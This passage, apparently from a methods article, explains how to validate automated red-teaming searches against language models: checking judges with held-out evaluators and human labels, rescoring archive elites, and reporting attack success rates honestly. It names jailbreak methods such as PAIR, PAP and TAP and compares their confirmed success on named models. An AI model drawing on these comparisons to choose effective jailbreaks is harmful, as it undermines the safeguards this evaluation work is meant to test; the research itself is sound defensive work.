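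*Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that drew four million responses from a small Qwen 2.5 model. Two automated judges classified the responses, and people then labelled 500 of them blind. Only 14% of the successes reported by one judge, Granite, were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest prompts, people labelled 97 responses that only Granite had accepted and found two of them harmful.

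### How a search adds to the errors

The example assumes that the scorer wrongly accepts 5% of failures throughout the run, but selection tends to raise that rate. When a wrongly accepted prompt becomes a parent, its variants tend to draw the same kind of misleading response, so later candidates can mislead the scorer more often than early ones, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

A search that stops at the first acceptance can also record a success through scorer error alone. Suppose the target never complies and the scorer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each response. Within 50 attempts, the search has a 92% chance of recording a success. That success would reveal almost nothing about the target, because an unsafe target would produce one too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the general rule that the evidence in a result depends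 on how differently the procedure performs against safe and unsafe models. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both therefore provides no evidence.

### Step 1: score the archive with another model family

The first check is to score every elite with a held-out evaluator from a different model family. This takes only 100 calls for a Rainbow Teaming archive. If the evaluator rejects many attacks that the in-loop scorer accepted, the search may have learned to exploit its scorer.

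*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) applied a strict version of this check to current models. Five judges, each from a different model family, rated every response that the in-loop scorer had flagged, and an attack counted only if at least four of them rated the response harmful. The table shows the share of flagged attacks that the panel confirmed. PAIR repeatedly refines one prompt, PAP uses persuasion, and TAP is the branching search from *Tree of Attacks*.

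| Attack method | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.6% | 15.5% | – |
| PAP | 54.1% | 55.2% | 71.8% |
| TAP | 59.9% | 54.4% | 93.8% |

Errors this uneven can change which attack looks best. If the in-loop scorer gave PAIR and TAP the same success rate against Opus 4.8, TAP's confirmed rate would be about 3.5 times PAIR's.

A single held-out evaluator may not be enough, because evaluators differ in strictness. Four of the panel's judges labeled 58% to 67% of the responses harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20% harmful. Two evaluators' scores can also differ partly because they define success differently, as in Ferret's results, where only one evaluator took risk categories into account.

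Comparing early and late acceptances helps distinguish overfitting from a difference in definitions. Suppose the held-out evaluator rejects 10% of the attacks accepted in the first 100 iterations and 40% of those accepted in the last 100. A constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain the increase. If the search were finding better attacks, the rejection rate should fall.

The evaluator also has to be independent of the search, unlike the one in RainbowPlus, which came from the same family as the in-loop scorer. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) acknowledges that Llama Guard, one of its three judges, had guided several of the attack searches the paper studied, so only the other two were independent for those attacks. The three judges also agreed poorly, with a kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

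*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that on several harmful requests, the four judges agreed almost completely with one another but not with the human labels. Because judges can agree and still be wrong, the next check has to involve people.

### Step 2: label a sample by hand

Samvelyan and colleagues found agreement rates of 78% to 83% in 2024, but they used only 100 responses. Each rate therefore has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too imprecise to establish that GPT-4 was a better evaluator than Llama Guard. Agreement rates also combine missed successes with wrongly accepted failures, and these errors matter very differently when successes are rare.

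Several later studies measured the two separately. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for audio-language models, compared a language-model judge with people on 500 responses. They agreed on 90.8%, but the judge flagged 43 harmless responses and missed only three harmful ones. All 43 refused first, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. *AgenticRed* compared its in-loop judge, the HarmBench classifier, with the majority vote of several people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested a combination of three evaluators on 600 human-labelled responses. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested theirs on 859 responses that 12 models gave to ten kinds of attack.

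The last column applies each study's error rates to a search in which 2% of candidates succeed.

| Study | Successes missed | Failures wrongly accepted | Accepted attacks that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSteer | 1.6% | 13.7% | 13% |
| AgenticRed | 6.8% | 25.0% | 7% |
| AI Security Leaderboard | 23.6% | 2.3% | 40% |
| MLCommons | 16.4% | 37.9% | 4% |

The evaluator that missed the most successes would produce by far the cleanest archive, because when successes are rare, a low rate of wrong acceptances matters much more than catching every success.

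Judges often count failed attacks as successes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) audited the safety classifier WildGuard by hand and found that it labelled many refusals as compliance but made few errors in the other direction. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Some judges do well even on difficult material. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 91% of 80 responses they had chosen to be hard to classify, though that judge had not guided a search for attacks.

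The last column of the table is probably too pessimistic, because plain refusals are easy to recognise. For example, the evaluator used by Maple and colleagues wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in the labelled sample, but it flagged only 18.65% of all responses to attacks in the benchmark itself. At the first rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses even if all of them had been safe. The labelled sample must therefore have been much harder to judge than the benchmark.

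### Why another automated judge can't settle the question

The check should estimate the false-discovery rate, the share of accepted attacks that don't work, which is 73% in the opening example. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) discusses this problem unusually openly. Its search uses one judge, Qwen3-8B, to score the candidates, and the reported success rate of 100% is based on the same judge's verdicts. The search stops when the judge accepts a candidate, so any response it wrongly accepts counts as a success and is never revisited.

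They rescored the accepted attacks using the rubrics of two public benchmarks, and every attack passed. They note that this check can find false positives but can't put an upper limit on the false-discovery rate. The search selected these responses because they satisfied its judge, and a second automated judge may wrongly accept them for the same reasons.

Alotaibi and Ahmed got a less reassuring result when they had Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 and a Mistral model rate the same 365 responses. They describe Qwen3-8B as the strictest judge, but their published counts, if labelled correctly, show it was the most lenient. It accepted 237 responses, compared with 223 for the Mistral model and 189 for GPT-4. GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) of the responses that Qwen3-8B accepted, although GPT-4 may have been wrong about some of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed propose checking a sample with human labels and a trusted evaluator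 that is not used in the search.

### How many responses to label

A team can estimate the false-discovery rate by drawing accepted attacks at random and having people label them without seeing the scorer's verdicts. If $n$ is the number of labelled attacks and $p$ is the share that people reject, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If people reject 50 of 200 attacks, the estimated rejection rate is 25%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 800 labels. A sample of 200 is enough for an overall figure but not for comparing risk categories, because with 20 labels per category, each category's margin would be about 19 points. If an archive has 100 elites, people can label all of them.

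Labellers need a written definition of success, because reasonable people define it differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, they required a response to be relevant, operationally compliant and, for technical requests, detailed enough for an expert to assess. Having several people label some of the same responses also helps. When nine reviewers labelled 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 on whether a response treated the behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave usable help.

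The sample should also include responses the scorer rejected, because the accepted ones don't show what it missed. In *Escaping Alignment*, people found three harmful responses among 96 that both judges had rated harmless. If that 3% rate holds for all such responses, the judges missed more than 100,000 harmful ones, though a sample of 96 makes this estimate very uncertain.

Multiplying a reported ASR by the share of accepted attacks that people confirm gives a rough correction for false positives. The correction can reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it.

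Another method corrects for both kinds of error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha},$$

where $\theta$ is the true success rate, $q$ the share of responses the judge accepts, $s$ the share of successes it catches, and $\alpha$ the share of failures it wrongly accepts. The opening example has $q = 0.067$, $s = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives the correct answer of 2%.

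The result is very sensitive to $\alpha$ when successes are rare. Estimating $\alpha$ at 4% would give a success rate of 3.1%, and estimating it at 6% would give 0.8%. Measuring $\alpha$ to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-labelled failures, and running the judge on more responses doesn't reduce that number. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that with 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions, the corrected difference between them could lie anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the labelled sample.

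### Step 3: score the elites again

Some elites hold their cells because random error raised their scores. Suppose 20 candidates compete for one cell. Nineteen have a true score of 0.50 and one has a true score of 0.60, but each measured score includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the search scores each candidate once and keeps the highest scorer, the best candidate wins only 23% of the time. The winning score is typically around 0.70, although the winner's true score averages about 0.52. The search then rejects a new candidate whose true and measured scores are both 0.65, even though it is better than all 20.

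*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) describes the same problem for MAP-Elites in noisy settings, where a solution with a lucky score can keep its place ahead of one that performs better on average. The usual remedy is to evaluate each solution several times and use the mean. In the example, averaging four scores per candidate halves the random error and raises the best candidate's chance of winning to 56%, but it takes four times as many scoring calls.

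A search can make fewer calls by rescoring only candidates that appear to beat the elite, before accepting them. It should average the new scores and leave out the first, which is likely to be too high because the candidate was selected for it. A good candidate will still be rejected if its first score happens to fall below the elite's.

Elites need occasional rescoring as well. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) uses 25% of its evaluations to rescore existing elites and keeps every score, so its estimates improve during the run. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) avoids re-evaluation by keeping several solutions per cell and using earlier ones to estimate the value of current ones. Neither method was designed for red-teaming, where similar prompts can produce very different responses.

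The source of the noise determines which step to repeat. A classifier usually gives the same response the same score, so the search has to send the prompt to the target again and score the new response. If the noise comes from a language-model judge, scoring the old response again will reveal it.

At the end of a run, a team can draw a new response for every elite and compare the new scores with the stored ones. A small drop is normal, because the search selected for high scores. A large drop, such as a fall in the average from 0.90 to 0.70, means luck accounts for much of the archive's apparent quality. A success rate based on the new responses is a fairer measure of how well the prompts work.

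### Step 4: read the log of archive updates

If the first three checks show that an archive is bad, a log can help researchers find when it went wrong. For every proposed replacement, the search should record the iteration, the cell, both prompts and responses, the scores or votes, and the decision. A held-out evaluator can then score the archive as it stood every 100 iterations. This takes at most 2,000 calls for a run with 2,000 iterations and 100 cells.

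| In-loop scores | Held-out scores | Replacements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continuing | Real progress |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Continuing | Overfitting to the scorer |
| At the maximum | Flat | Rare | Saturation |
| Flat | Flat | Continuing | Noisy scores |

When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced their judge with Llama Guard scores, the scores saturated. A pairwise judge gives no scores to plot, so the log can show only whether replacements continue while held-out scores stay flat. If they do, that would suggest that the judge's verdicts are inconsistent or its preferences are circular.

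A flat held-out curve can miss real improvement in the attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks during optimisation and found no clear rise in human-rated harmfulness. But people had labelled only responses that an automated judge had already accepted. The attacks could have become better at overcoming refusals without making the accepted responses more harmful.

If a team uses the held-out curve to decide when to stop the search, the held-out evaluator has influenced the result. The team then needs another evaluator or human labels to measure the final success rate.

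### What makes two success rates comparable

An attack success rate depends on the whole testing procedure as well as the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a comparison can be wrong even when the same judge scores both systems. In its example, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each system, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches 76% of successes on the first system and wrongly accepts 16% of failures. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. A report should therefore name the judge's version and prompt, and give its error rates separately for each target and attack method.

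It should also state the threshold and what counts as success. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt to help, and others require the response to fulfil the harmful request.

The number of attempts per prompt can matter even more. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, that reported 89% success for an attack that could choose the best of 392 responses and 31% for one that had a single response per prompt. In their own test on the 7B version, they sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded for 83% of the requests. A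 search that reports the best of many responses needs to beat this baseline.

Researchers should report how they chose the iteration, because picking the best one, as Pala and colleagues did, favours iterations that scored well by chance. If an archive's measured rate varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the highest of 20 independent measurements will be about 7 points too high on average. Successive archives share many elites, so the actual bias would be smaller. Choosing the iteration before the run avoids this bias.

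The last item is the number of calls to the mutator, the target and the scorer, listed separately and including calls for discarded candidates and failed runs. A method that reaches 90% after 2,000 calls to the target isn't directly comparable with one that reaches 80% after 200.

A report of a zero success rate needs the same details. By Kaur's calculation, a team needs 299 independent prompts without a harmful response to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. That assumes the evaluator catches every harmful response. If it catches 90% of them, the team needs 332 prompts.

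A full statement of a result can be short, as in this invented example. A named version of a held-out evaluator, with its rubric attached, graded 82 of 100 elites at least 4 out of 5, based on one new response from the target for each elite. The team had decided in advance to test the elites from iteration 2,000, by which point the search had used 4,000 mutator calls, 2,000 target calls and 8,000 judge calls. People read all 82 responses and rejected 12, leaving 70 confirmed attacks.
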